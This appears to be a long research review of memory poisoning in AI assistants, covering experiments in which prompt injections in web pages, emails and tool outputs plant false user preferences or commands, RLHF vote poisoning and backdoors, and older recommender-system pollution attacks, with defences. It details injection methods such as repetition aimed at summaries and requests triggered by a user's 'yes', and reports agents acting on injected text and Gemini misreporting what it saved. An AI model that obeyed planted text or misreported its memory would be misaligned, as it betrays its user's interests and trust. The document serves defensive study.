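The attack should change about half of the relevant later conversations, based on the product of the injection, retrieval and usage rates. This is a rough estimate because the rates come from different samples. The injection rate covers all 500 behaviour goals, while the retrieval and usage rates each cover 100 and were measured on sentences the model had saved on direct request. The estimate holds only if sentences planted by an attack are retrieved and used as often as those. The usage rate also has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

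Pulipaka and colleagues checked this by following the same examples through all three stages. GPT-5.5 saved 100% of the sentences, fetched 95.0% of those and used 61.1% of the ones it fetched, so it used 58.0% of all the sentences. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, multiplying the separate rates gives about 40%, but the measured result was 52.0%. This method gave too low an estimate for both models, mostly because they used the sentences from real attacks more often than the stand-ins. With samples this small, some of the gap may be chance.

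On related questions, the end-to-end rate for behaviour goals ranged from 41.0% for GPT-5.4 to 73.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro across the five models tested, which did not include DeepSeek. For action goals, the rate was between 60% and 66% for four models and 3% for Sonnet. On unrelated questions, no model exceeded 1% for behaviour goals or 5% for action goals.

Even the end-to-end rate covers only users who have already given the assistant a hostile document and later ask a related question. The risk to an ordinary person also depends on how often both happen, which the experiment did not measure. Related questions will come up often if the planted preference is for a grocer, but may not come up for years if it is a false opinion about refrigerators.

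### Tests on live products

All of these rates come from simulated assistants, so the researchers also tried 25 attacks by hand on each of four public websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the planted sentence in 24 of 25 cases, Kimi in 22 and Gemini in 16. In several of its failures, Gemini replied that it could not form memories, though the feature was on, or that it had saved something that did not appear in the list of saved memories.

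The live tests used only attacks that had already worked on the same model in the laboratory, so Claude's score of 24 out of 25 does not contradict its injection rates of 64.2% and 6.5%. The tests were meant to check whether the simulation resembled the product, and a perfect simulation would have led to a score near 25 for every product. Claude's sample also contained 19 behaviour goals and six action goals, while the other three products each had 13 behaviour goals and 12 action goals.

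In manual tests on the real Claude site, 18 of 19 attacks with behaviour goals succeeded. This implies an injection rate of about 61% if the attacks that failed against the simulated Claude would also fail on the real site. The researchers did not try those attacks, so the true rate could be higher. The manual tests confirm that companies' actual products can store a stranger's sentence as the user's own, but they stopped at saving, so they do not show how often the products later use it.

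### When the memory is already full

An assistant that someone has used for a year holds many memories besides the planted one, and carries out many tasks unrelated to it. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent in conditions closer to these. The agent carries out a long series of ordinary tasks involving office work, travel, banking and Slack messages, and its memory updates itself after each one. During the first task, the researchers add a hostile text once to a tool's output. They then count how often the agent does what the attacker wanted.

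The hostile texts here are mostly commands, such as to transfer ten dollars or send a particular email. Only the travel goal, to recommend a certain hotel, resembles a product preference. The main experiments used GPT-5.6-Luna with five open-source memory systems. In the hardest version, the memory held an average of 48 recorded conversations, around 500 messages, before the attack.

| Memory system | Saved | Fetched, share of later tasks | Acted on, share of later tasks | Acted on at least once, share of runs |
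|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.6% | 38.0% | 4.7% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 5.3% | 1.5% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 96.0% | 7.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 47.6% | 19.4% | 2.6% | 21.8% |
| Memora | 96.8% | 44.2% | 5.3% | 45.2% |

Four of the five systems saved the text almost every time, although Yang and colleagues also counted fragments of it, which might not pass Pulipaka and colleagues' stricter test. The agents rarely acted on the text. On the same series of tasks without the earlier conversations in memory, they had acted on it in 2.7% to 14.3% of later tasks. Letta had the highest rate without those conversations, but its rate dropped to zero with them. Letta keeps a small block of text that the agent always sees, and Yang and colleagues think the existing memories may have kept the hostile text out of that block.

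A system can also store hostile text without retrieving it. Graphiti keeps each session as an episode but answers searches with short facts extracted from it. In one banking run, the episode contained the hostile text word for word, but the facts Graphiti returned left it out.

A low success rate per task can still affect many runs. An average run had about 21 tasks after the attack, and with Memora nearly half of the runs contained at least one success. If every task had carried an independent 5.3% risk, the share would have been about two thirds, so the successes were clustered in some runs. An attacker seeking a harmful payment needs only one success, while a grocer who wants regular business would care more about the share of tasks.

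The hostile text also spread within memory. When an agent retrieved and acted on it, the system could save a record of the session that repeated the instruction. In one version of the experiment, all tasks came from one area of work and the researchers had tuned the text to each memory system. Of the tasks that retrieved the text, between 37% and 63% retrieved a later copy, with or without the original. A user who deletes the original entry may therefore leave copies behind.

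Much of the gap between these results and those of Pulipaka and colleagues comes from what each team counted. Pulipaka and colleagues' high rates are for questions chosen to be related to the planted sentence, and their rates for unrelated questions are about as low as those in *MemoryDojo*. Yang and colleagues calculated their rate over all later tasks, most of which were outside the area the attacker targeted. When they separated the two in the runs without earlier conversations, agents acted on the text in 11% to 38% of tasks within that area and in at most 6.4% of those outside it. The rate reached 46.3% with Letta when the tasks came from a single area and the texts were tuned.

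Some of the difference is probably real. In a full memory, the planted sentence competes with more entries, and a model is more likely to reject a command to move money than a liking for a shop. Pulipaka and colleagues' rates are probably the better guide to fake preferences about things the user often asks about, though they should be lowered for a crowded memory. How much lower is unclear, because *MemoryDojo* tested hardly any preferences.

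The results also may not hold for other models. Besides GPT-5.6-Luna, Yang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, but they tested these three only with an initially empty memory and on tasks from one area. Neither team tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon. It would be unwise to guess how often these models save planted sentences from the rates of older models, because GPT-5.5's rate fell from 97% to 3% when only the setup around it changed.

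## Why assistants save preferences without checking them

In most of these experiments, the memory system stored whatever the model sent it, without any check. A useful check on "The user prefers Fernley's" would have to establish who said it, whether that person meant it as a preference, which choices it applies to, and for how long.

### What current designs record

Some research designs record part of this. In *HabitusMem*, each memory is a line with four fields: the claim, the evidence for it, its scope and its status. If a user orders oat milk for one delivery only, the scope field keeps that order from affecting later ones. If she takes back a liking for spicy food, the status field marks it as retracted. *MAESTRO* (2026), a design for assistants with a graphical interface, stores explicit wishes and constraints but does not treat picking an option as a preference. *CarryOn* (2026),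 which describes a robot assistant, saves lasting instructions such as "always cook 2 eggs from now on" but not one-time requests such as "no salt this time".

Better-known memory systems record less. According to *LEDGER* (2026), Mem0 overwrites the old text when a fact changes. Zep records the period in which a fact held and, according to *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), marks contradicted facts as invalid instead of deleting them. *Persistent Memory*, Nous Research's documentation for the Hermes agent, shows entries as plain sentences with no field for any of the four points. *Jev-Mem* (2026) includes a test that separates a person's own preferences from somebody else's, but in the configuration it describes, the system keeps every valid observation regardless of the result.

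A source field also doesn't help if a model fills it in wrongly, as the memory systems did in the Role Grounding experiments. *LEDGER* relies less on the model, which only proposes claims that fixed rules then accept or reject. One rule rejects a claim if its value does not appear in the source, and another ranks the sources to decide which value takes priority when values conflict. These rules might still accept "The user prefers Fernley's", because the shop's name appears on the web page and our user has never named another grocer.

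An assistant can go wrong even when it has the source of a preference right, if it drops the preference's scope or date. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a supplier's document in which an attacker has placed payment instructions valid until 30 June. The agent saves them as the supplier's preference without the date, and in July it pays an obsolete account.

This kind of error can happen without an attacker. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) simulated everyday conversations with an agent called OpenClaw and scored the changes in its memory for risky new defaults, such as acting without confirmation. The agent turned passing requests into permanent rules. With Kimi K2.5, one of the four models, ordinary chats scored 4.52 on average, within the range of 4.03 to 4.64 for chats with an added prompt injection.

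### Four routes into memory

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four *write channels*, the routes by which text gets into an agent's memory. (A different group studied the donated ChatGPT histories.) The channels differ in what triggers a save and what determines the content saved.

In the simplest case, the agent receives a direct instruction to save a preference. The instruction may come from the user or from a prompt injection, such as a line on a web page asking the agent to remember that the user prefers to skip two-factor authentication. The agent saves the preference either way. In a variant, the instruction takes effect only after the user gives an ordinary reply such as "yes", as in Rehberger's attack on Gemini.

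An agent can also have a standing rule to save whatever seems relevant, which the model applies to everything it reads. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes a broadly similar feature in Claude Code, its programming assistant, which writes its own notes based on the user's corrections and preferences. An attacker can plant a false preference in the memory of an agent with such a rule without asking it to save anything. If an email mentions in passing that the user wants login checks skipped on company devices, the agent may save this because it looks like a useful fact about her.

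A third channel is the summary of the conversation that an agent writes and keeps when its context fills up or the session ends. Models tend to treat repetition as a sign of importance. If a document states in several places, in different words, that returning customers can skip two-factor authentication, the claim is more likely to end up in the summary. *Memory-Orchestrated Semantic System (MOSS)* (2026) describes OpenAI's "Dreaming" memory as a background process that continuously builds a profile from past conversations. Users would find it hard to approve individual memories in a system like that, because it doesn't save them at any single moment.

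Finally, some agents save a finished task as a reusable procedure. If a misleading file causes an agent to fetch settings from an attacker's address while setting up software, the saved procedure will include that step. Similarly, a shopping agent that ordered from Fernley's because of a misleading page could save a weekly-shop procedure that always orders there. That procedure would send the user to Fernley's even though it contains no statement about her preferences.

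### Weak points along the way

Dash and colleagues list nine weaknesses that make these channels exploitable. The one that most directly affects preferences is that typically no program checks an entry after the model decides to save it and before it is saved. Hermes is a partial exception. According to Nous Research's current documentation, it scans new entries for signs of prompt injection, credential theft and hidden characters, and it can require the user's approval, though this is off by default. But an entry such as "User prefers Fernley's" contains no hostile pattern for such a scan to detect.

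The saving rules are also vague. OpenClaw instructed the model to save relevant or important information, and almost any statement about what a user likes would qualify.

The model also tends to lose track of where information came from, because it reads everything in a single context. Prompts for writing summaries add to the problem because they usually don't include instructions to separate trusted from untrusted material, so a summary can merge the user's own statements with a web page's claims about her.

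In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They wrote 350 pairs of conversation histories. In one history of each pair, the user states a claim herself. In the other, the same claim comes only from another source, such as an outside suggestion that she never takes up. They gave the histories to seven models under seven sets of saving instructions, most adapted from existing systems such as Mem0 and Letta. In 48 of the 49 combinations of model and instructions, the model saved some claims with more authority than their source justified, such as by recording an outside suggestion as the user's preference. The remaining combination avoided this only because it saved none of the claims.

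On average, the models left out 74.0% of the claims that did not come from the user. They kept 8.2% with the source intact and 17.8%, about two thirds of those they kept, in a form that implied too much authority. The agents that later used such memories could not tell whether the user had authorised an action. When Zhan and colleagues gave them a memory with its source removed, the agents took the requested action in 49.4% of the cases where the user had authorised it and in 50.3% of those where she had not.

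### Two agents, one model

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a test with 3,240 cases, to measure how well attacks on these channels work. Each case hides hostile content in something the agent reads for an ordinary task, such as an email or a file. The researchers then check whether the agent saved the content. If it did, they open a new session and ask a related question to see whether the saved entry affects the response. They tested OpenClaw and Hermes, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B.

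| Attack | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: later influence, share of saved | Hermes: saved | Hermes: later influence, share of saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request to save | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
| Request that waits for the user's "yes" | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
| Repetition aimed at the summary | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
| Plausible statement with no request | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
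| Invented record of a past task | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
| Hostile step in a reusable procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.33% | 61.67% |
| Average | 34.25% | 17.40% | 66.67% | 64.70% |

Dash and colleagues call the later influence a "retrieval" rate, but it counts only cases where the agent both has the entry in its context and acts on it, so it combines what Pulipaka and colleagues measured separately as retrieval and usage. Multiplying the two rates for each attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.

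Since both agents used the same model, the programs around it must account for most of the gap. Hermes has a more permissive saving rule, which matters most when the hostile text makes no request. A plausible statement, the kind of attack closest to a planted preference, got into OpenClaw's memory in 8.33% of cases and into Hermes's in 64.50%. Hermes also loads its whole memory into the context at the start of every session, including any planted entry. In OpenClaw, a planted entry has no effect unless the agent retrieves it with a search tool.

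Dash and colleagues give another, less certain reason. They say hostile text easily pushes Hermes past a 2,200-character limit, after which it condenses its memory. Nous Research says 2,200 characters is the maximum size of the agent's notes and that they are not condensed automatically. Instead, the program returns an error, and the agent has to shorten or remove entries itself. The software may have changed since the test.

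The paper lists two limits. The tests used only one model, and another might behave differently. In the tests for email, Slack and web browsing, the agent also received the hostile text as a labelled block next to the user's request and was told to treat it as untrusted, whereas a working agent would fetch the text with a tool. The test cases include attempts to steal credentials and data, and the published rates do not separate these from attempts to plant preferences. Existing detectors for prompt injection missed at least about a third of the attacks.

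Later results suggest that the gap between the two agents is not fixed. Chen and colleagues ran 310 cases on both agents with three other models: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiniMax-M3 and GPT-5.5. With the agents' own memory systems, the hostile content was saved and later caused the intended harm in about 52% of cases on OpenClaw and 53% on Hermes, averaged over the three models. Some of these attacks arrive as direct instructions in the chat, a type of attack that Dash and colleagues excluded, so Hermes's permissive saving rule may have made less difference.

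### The case for light checking

Designers have reason to let assistants save preferences and rarely ask about them, because every confirmation takes some of the user's attention. Users had requested hardly any of the memories in the donated ChatGPT histories, so an assistant that asked about all the others would interrupt people often. Hermes lets the user choose. By default, it saves without approval and displays a short notice that the memory has changed, without showing the content. If she switches approval on, it shows her the proposed entry or holds it for later review.

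Asking the user also helps only if she knows what she is agreeing to. On both agents in MPBench, the attack triggered by an ordinary "yes" planted its text more often than a direct request did.

Strict rules for saving preferences can exclude real ones. *Self-Evolving LLM Memory Extraction Across Heterogeneous Tasks* (2026) includes a rule that a preference must appear in at least two conversations before it is saved. That rule would drop our user's vegetarian diet if she mentioned it only once, while an attacker could get past it by repeating himself. Requiring evidence for each memory can also exclude real preferences. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) warns that a valid memory can look unsupported if it rests on several remarks and the system cited only one of them.

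Benchmarks add to the pressure to save more. The scoring instructions in *PERMA* (2026), a test of personalised memory, treat missing a core preference as a "major failure". They also penalise invented preferences, so a system cannot score well just by saving everything.

Zhan and colleagues tested a cautious rule that gave each memory the lowest authority of any source in the conversation it came from. Unauthorised actions fell from 50.3% to 5.1%, but authorised ones also fell, from 49.4% to 5.1%. When each memory instead had a correct label for its own source, unauthorised actions fell to 5.8% and authorised ones rose to 53.9%. This weakens the designers' argument, because much of the loss of authorised actions under the strict rule came from not knowing each memory's source. However, the labels assume that the user's own messages express her wishes, which is wrong when she pastes in an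 article.

Mistakes can be hard to delete later, which weakens another possible argument for saving preferences with little checking. When Chen and colleagues asked agents to repair their own poisoned memories, the agents removed the hostile content in 86.3% of cases, but did so without losing legitimate memories in only 56.1%. Light checking is easier to defend for a preference for short answers, where a mistake does little harm, than for permission to skip a login check.

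### Votes that train the model

Users also express preferences by giving answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A company can use these votes to train its model further, as part of *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which adjusts a model towards answers that people prefer. Like other poisoned training data, a false vote can affect everyone who uses the model, even though it isn't saved in an assistant's memory.

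Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, studied what one ordinary user could do with votes alone. Their main experiments used a training method called KTO, which minimises

L = E[1 − σ(f β (r(x, y) − z₀(x)))], where r(x, y) = log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)).

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and f is the vote, +1 or −1. The model in training gives the answer a probability of π(y | x), and the model before training gave it π₀(y | x). The term z₀ is a baseline for how far training has shifted the model on that prompt, β sets the strength of the effect, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. E is the average over all the votes. When an answer has an upvote, making it more probable lowers L. The formula doesn't take into account who voted or whether they meant it.

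The attacker can choose the prompt and vote on the model's answer, but cannot write the answer. So he asks the model to pick at random between a true answer and a false one, and upvotes the false one when it appears. The random choice produces the false answer often enough for him to upvote it, but not so often that training has little left to change.

Hillel and colleagues tested this mainly on Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, with 2,000 training examples, 10% of them poisoned. One attack aimed to make the model treat an invented animal as real. In multiple-choice questions, the model chose the false claim 5% of the time before the attack and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker had added the target question to his prompts. With false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. The model's score on a standard test of general ability hardly changed.

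False votes can influence a model even when honest votes far outnumber them. In the financial-news test, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones still produced a rate of 73%. The researchers suggest that the poisoned votes all push the model in one direction, while the ordinary ones concern other things and don't cancel them.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. It wrote insecure code in 60% of the programming tasks, but it went back to its earlier answers about the invented animal and the financial news at the usual doses of poisoned examples. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, only 16% of its answers were false. The attack had an effect of 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open answers with DPO, another training method, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to KTO, which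 is hard to reconcile with KTO's figures of 51% and 65%. They did not test a commercial service, which may filter votes or limit how much one account can contribute.

Attackers in earlier studies had more control over the data. In 2023, Rando and Tramèr used poisoned human feedback to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model drop its safeguards. In 2024, Baumgärtner and colleagues injected false preference pairs into the training data. According to Hillel and colleagues, such attacks generally assume the attacker can write both the prompt and the answer.

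*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) mathematically analyses attacks on DPO that reverse existing votes. In October, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) still described defences against targeted attacks as a research gap, and proposed training methods that tolerate a limited number of reversed votes. Both papers cite a 2025 theoretical result by Nika and colleagues that an attacker who can only add false preferences may need a large number of them. In *LLM Hypnosis*, the weak effect on open answers fits that result better than the multiple-choice scores do.

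## How recommender systems treat clicks, views and fake signals

Recommender systems choose which videos, products or articles to show someone on sites such as YouTube and Amazon. They have been guessing people's preferences for much longer than AI assistants have. Some of their evidence is *explicit feedback*, a deliberate statement of preference such as a star rating or a click on "not interested". Far more is *implicit feedback*, behaviour from which the system infers a preference, such as a click, a view or a purchase.

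Implicit feedback is easy to misread. Someone who buys a jar of olives may love olives or may be buying them for a guest. Designers of recommender systems have therefore developed ways to give doubtful signals less weight, and an assistant could use some of them before saving a memory such as "The user prefers Fernley's."

### Preference and confidence

Hu, Koren and Volinsky built a recommender for a digital television service, which they described in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (2008). They had four weeks of viewing records from about 300,000 set-top boxes, but no ratings. The records were ambiguous because a television may be on while the viewer sleeps, and a viewer who has never watched a programme may dislike it or not know it exists.

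Their answer was to turn each record into two numbers. Let r_ui be the number of times user u has watched programme i, so that 2 means two full viewings and 0.7 means 70% of one. The *preference* p_ui is a yes or a no:

p_ui = 1 if r_ui > 0, and p_ui = 0 if r_ui = 0.

The *confidence* c_ui measures how much evidence stands behind that yes or no:

c_ui = 1 + α r_ui.

The constant α sets how fast confidence grows, and Hu and colleagues got good results with α = 40. In this model, repeated viewing makes it more certain that a person likes something, but does not mean she likes it more. For example, she may see her favourite film once and watch a series she quite likes every week.

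The method then gives each user a vector x_u and each programme a vector y_i, and predicts the preference by multiplying the two, x_u · y_i. It looks for the vectors that minimise

Σ c_ui (p_ui − x_u · y_i)² + λ (Σ ‖x_u‖² + Σ ‖y_i‖²).

The first sum covers every pair of a user and a programme, including those with no viewing. The squared bracket is the prediction error. Confidence multiplies it, so a mistake about a well-supported preference adds more to the total. The λ term keeps the vectors small, which stops the model from fitting noise in the data.

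Suppose a shopping site uses this formula and counts visits to shops. Our user has visited her usual grocer twenty times, and a hostile web page has forged one visit to Fernley's. The preference is 1 for both shops, but the confidence is 1 + 40 × 1 = 41 for Fernley's and 1 + 40 × 20 = 801 for the usual grocer. If the model currently predicts 0.2 for each, the weighted errors are

41 × (1 − 0.2)² ≈ 26 and 801 × (1 − 0.2)² ≈ 513.

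Correcting the prediction for her usual grocer reduces the model's error almost twenty times as much as correcting the one for the shop with the forged visit. A shop she has never visited has a preference of 0 and a confidence of 1, so the same prediction of 0.2 adds only 0.04 to the error. Twenty real visits therefore far outweigh the forged one, but the forged visit still gives its shop much more weight than a shop she has never visited.

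Not every version of the method protects her this well. Some programmes in the television data had hundreds of recorded viewings, so for their experiments Hu and colleagues used a logarithm:

c_ui = 1 + α log(1 + r_ui / ε), with ε = 10⁻⁸.

If α is still 40, one viewing now gives a confidence of about 738 and twenty give about 858, so a single planted viewing would weigh nearly as much as twenty real ones.

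The weights made the recommendations more accurate. Hu and colleagues ranked all the programmes for each user and checked where the ones she watched the following week fell in her list. On this scale, 0% is the top of the list, and a random order would average 50%. With vectors of 100 numbers, the average was 8.56% with confidence weights, 10.49% without them, and 13.40% when the model took the raw counts as preferences. Since the logarithm gives twenty viewings barely more weight than one, most of the gain probably came from counting viewings more heavily than absences. The experiment had no attacker, so it doesn't measure how well the weights resist one.

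A remembered sentence usually has no counterpart to c_ui. "The user prefers Fernley's" is either in the assistant's memory or not. The similarity score used to retrieve it measures how closely it relates to the question, not how likely it is to be true. A sentence saved from one line on a web page looks the same as one supported by a year of orders. Words like "always" and "sometimes" can convey some confidence, but an attacker can influence the wording too.

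Hu and colleagues' model also lets a designer trace a recommendation back to its causes. The predicted preference for item i can be rewritten as

Σ s_ij c_uj,

where the sum covers the items j that the user has already watched and s_ij is the similarity between i and j for that user. Each past action adds its own term. For one viewer, the five largest terms accounted for 35% to 40% of each of three recommendations. On the shopping site, this sum would reveal that the visit to Fernley's had pushed up some other shop. No comparable sum exists for a language model's answer. Even the recommender's trace ends at a recorded visit, though, and can't establish who made it.

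### Discounting doubtful signals

Counting is only one way to judge a signal. Hu and colleagues also looked at how a viewing came about. When a television stays on one channel for hours, the viewer probably chose the first programme and not the fifth. They therefore multiplied the t-th programme after a channel change by

e^(−(2t − 6)) / (1 + e^(−(2t − 6))).

The third programme gets half weight, and the fifth gets about 2%. An assistant could similarly give more weight to a diet the user mentioned unprompted than to one in a document she asked it to summarise.

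This kind of discount can't help when several people share an account. Hu and colleagues expected better predictions for heavy viewers because the system had more data on them, but accuracy hardly improved beyond the lightest group. They suspected that many heavy viewers were households sharing a television. If so, the recommender attributed real viewing to the wrong person, much as the memory systems in the Role Grounding experiments did with a quoted preference.

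Designers also correct for what the system showed, because a user cannot click on something that never appeared on her screen. Hu and colleagues gave all unwatched programmes the same low confidence, but suggested that a more careful model would account for whether the viewer could have known about each one. A common correction for clicks, *inverse propensity weighting*, estimates the probability that the system showed the user an item and divides the weight of her click by it. A click on a shop counts about 1.1 if the site had a 0.9 probability of showing it to her, and 10 if the probability was 0.1. This offsets the advantage of whatever the site displays most prominently.

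The correction assumes that the click is real, so a forged click on an obscure shop could receive the larger weight unless the site notices that it has no record of showing her the shop. A log of what appeared on the screen can therefore help reveal actions that the user had no opportunity to take.

The same log helps correct for a feedback loop that makes planted signals hard to recognise later. If the forged visit leads the site to promote Fernley's and our user then clicks on it five times, the count rises from 1 to 6 and the confidence from 41 to 241. Five of the six visits are real. Correcting for exposure gives those five less weight, because the site had been promoting the shop to her. An assistant has the same problem if it keeps suggesting Fernley's and then saves her orders as evidence of her taste. To correct for this, it needs a record of its own suggestions.

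Older signals usually deserve less weight. Hu and colleagues simply used the last four weeks, since a shorter period made predictions worse and a longer one added little. Another method shrinks a signal gradually:

w = 2^(−t/h),

where t is its age and h is the time in which it loses half its weight. With a half-life of 30 days, a visit from 90 days ago counts one eighth. Koren and Bell, in *Advances in Collaborative Filtering*, likewise treat models of change over time as a way to improve accuracy. Fading limits how long a planted signal can do harm, and some new memory designs for assistants use it. It works for taste in television, which changes, but an assistant that let an allergy fade at the same rate would be dangerous.

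### Forging one person's history

Most of these methods deal with accidents, but attackers also target recommenders. In *Take This Personally* (2013), Xing, Meng and colleagues showed that a web page could plant false activity in its visitors' histories on YouTube, Google and Amazon, which they called a *pollution attack*. They used *cross-site request forgery*, in which a page makes the visitor's browser send a request to another site in the background. If the visitor is logged in to that site, it records the request as her own action.

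On YouTube, the forged requests made it look as if the visitor had watched certain videos at length. The researchers chose videos that led YouTube to recommend the ones they wanted to promote. They tested the attack on new accounts by promoting 100 existing channels. Each time, the target videos appeared in the suggestions beside all 114 test videos and filled both of the personalised places in each list.

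Real accounts were harder to manipulate. Of 22 volunteers with long viewing histories, 14 (64%) found at least one target video in their suggestions all three times they checked. Among ten volunteers who let the researchers study their accounts more closely, the attack tended to work less well on those with longer histories, as one would expect if real views outweigh planted ones. There were clear exceptions, including an account with almost 3,500 views on which the attack worked nearly 80% of the time. YouTube seemed to favour longer videos, and the planted videos were longer than those it would otherwise have suggested to this user.

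*MemoryDojo* reports a similar result for assistants, which acted on hostile text less often when their memory was already full. In both cases, new users have the least protection.

The attack on Google planted searches in order to raise chosen pages in the visitor's later results. Google personalised results in two ways, and the attack did much better against the one that relied on the last few searches:

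| Starting position of the target page | Target for success | Recent searches | Whole search history |
|---|---|---|---|
| First page of results, below the top | Any higher position | 44% | 17% |
| Second or third page | First page | 28% | Less than 1% |

To count in the last column, a page also had to keep its new position through 20 unrelated searches. The researchers tried 25 sets of planted searches for each page and kept the best, so an attacker with a single attempt would do worse. They repeated the successful attacks on ten volunteers' accounts. About 97% of the attacks aimed at recent searches still worked, compared with 78% of those aimed at the whole history.

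Amazon gave a planted signal even more influence. One list on its home page used only the customer's latest search, so a single forged search determined its contents. Other lists used the products she had viewed most recently. Attacks on the 100 best-selling products in each of Amazon's 32 categories succeeded about 78% of the time, but the rate was only 5% for gift cards and 25% for films and television. Amazon labeled each list with the activity behind it, so an observant customer could have noticed a search she never made.

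Recommenders therefore don't always weigh their evidence more carefully than assistants do. In 2013, Amazon's search list had no more protection against a single false signal than an assistant's memory has today.

Advertising is a closer comparison. In *Your Online Interests*, Meng, Xing and colleagues (2014) studied how a dishonest website could make its visitors look like valuable customers. The site invisibly loads other companies' pages in a visitor's browser. The ad exchange, which auctions the advertising space, then records an interest the visitor doesn't have, and advertisers pay the site more to reach that visitor. To test this without deceiving real visitors, the researchers replayed a week of web browsing by 619 people. They planted visits in one copy of each person's profile, left another copy clean, and compared the ads each copy received over the next 50 hours.

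The results depended on how advertisers chose their audience. In *re-marketing*, a company advertises to people who have already visited its site. After the researchers planted a visit to one such company's site, its ads made up an average of 56% of all ads displayed, and up to 74%, compared with an average of 1.9% for profiles without the planted visit. When they planted visits to five companies' sites, the average rose to 88%.

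In *behavioural targeting*, advertisers choose people by the interests that the ad exchange infers from their overall browsing. Planting visits to a few health sites raised the share of health ads from 23% to 31%. Shopping had the largest rise of any category, at 12 percentage points.

The 74% in the paper's abstract is the highest share that one company's ads reached, while the 12% beside it is a change in a category's share. The gap would be smaller if both measured the same thing, but there is still good reason to expect one. A single visit puts a person on a company's re-marketing list, whatever else she has done online, while behavioural targeting weighs the planted visits against her other interests. Re-marketing companies also pursue people aggressively, which may explain part of the gap. A fake preference in an assistant's memory is more like an entry on a re-marketing list, because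 nothing else in the memory automatically offsets it.

These attacks would be harder now because major browsers have since restricted when they send a user's login details with a request from another site. Xing and colleagues proposed a similar protection for the service itself, in which a site gives each of its own pages a secret token and rejects any request without one. The drawback they noted is that the service can then no longer learn from what people do on other websites, which is how many services build their profiles. They also suggested a simpler check for YouTube, which received one signal when a video started and another when the user had supposedly watched for a long time. YouTube could ignore the second signal if it came too soon for the length of the video, though an attacker could get around this by delaying it.

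### Fake accounts

An attacker can also shift recommendations for many people at once, without changing their histories. Many recommenders use *collaborative filtering*, which learns from the behaviour of all users together. If people who buy lentils from one shop often buy rice from another, the system recommends the second shop to customers of the first. An attacker can create such a pattern by registering many fake accounts.

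One measure of the link between two items is the cosine similarity that memory systems also use, applied here to lists of who bought what. Suppose 400 people shop at a popular grocer, 100 others shop at Fernley's, and nobody shops at both. The similarity is 0. If one of the popular grocer's customers has a polluted history that also includes Fernley's, the similarity rises to about 0.005, which is too little to matter to anyone else. If the attacker instead creates 100 fake accounts that shop at both, it becomes

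100 / √(500 × 200) ≈ 0.32.

The system may now suggest Fernley's to all 400 real customers of the popular grocer. Pooling many users' behaviour weakens the effect of one false signal, but it also lets a coordinated group influence what the system suggests to people whose own histories are accurate.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Manipulation on Recommender Systems through Web Injection*, compare attacks like these. The table adds the fake preference:

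| Attack | What the attacker plants | Whose results change |
|---|---|---|
| Profile pollution | False activity in a real person's history | That person's |
| Fake accounts | Invented users with chosen ratings or purchases | Potentially everyone's |
| Fake co-visits | Visits to two items in quick succession | Those of anyone who looks at one of the two |
| Fake preference | A sentence in an assistant's memory | Those of the user whose memory holds it |

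Zhang and colleagues inserted code into unencrypted web pages as they passed through a Wi-Fi hotspot, a router or a proxy server. The code made the visitor's browser open chosen videos or products in the background. This pollutes each visitor's history, and with enough visitors it also creates a link between two items for everyone. In a controlled test, Xing and colleagues created such a link with fewer than 70 views per video, by having volunteers watch two videos from a new channel one after the other. A forged view of the first video then made YouTube recommend the second, which took the top place beside 80 of the 114 test videos.

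Zhang and colleagues list three ways to detect fake accounts. Statistical methods look for unusual patterns of ratings, classifiers learn to tell fake accounts from real ones, and data-reduction methods simplify the table of users and items, which can reveal groups of accounts that behave too much alike. These methods are not much use against profile pollution, in which the account and most of its activity are real.

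An assistant's memory normally holds one person's information, but the company that runs the assistant can compare entries across users. If thousands of users' memories recorded a liking for Fernley's in the same week, from the same web page, the company could detect the pattern even though each entry looked harmless on its own. It would have to analyse many users' memories, which many of them might not welcome, and it would still miss a preference that a stranger planted in only one person's memory.

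### When users say no

Recommender systems use counting and weighting for evidence they have to interpret. A click on "not interested" should need less interpretation, but it has often had less effect than users expect.

Mozilla's *Does this button work?* (2022) reports the largest independent experiment on this question. More than 22,700 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. Mozilla randomly assigned the volunteers to groups. In four groups the button sent YouTube one of the site's own signals, such as a dislike, and in a control group it sent nothing. The data cover December 2021 to June 2022, according to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*.

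Research assistants compared about 40,000 pairs of videos, each made up of one that a volunteer had rejected and one that YouTube recommended later. If the two were too similar, the later video counted as a bad recommendation. These are the reductions compared with the control group:

| Signal sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
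| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

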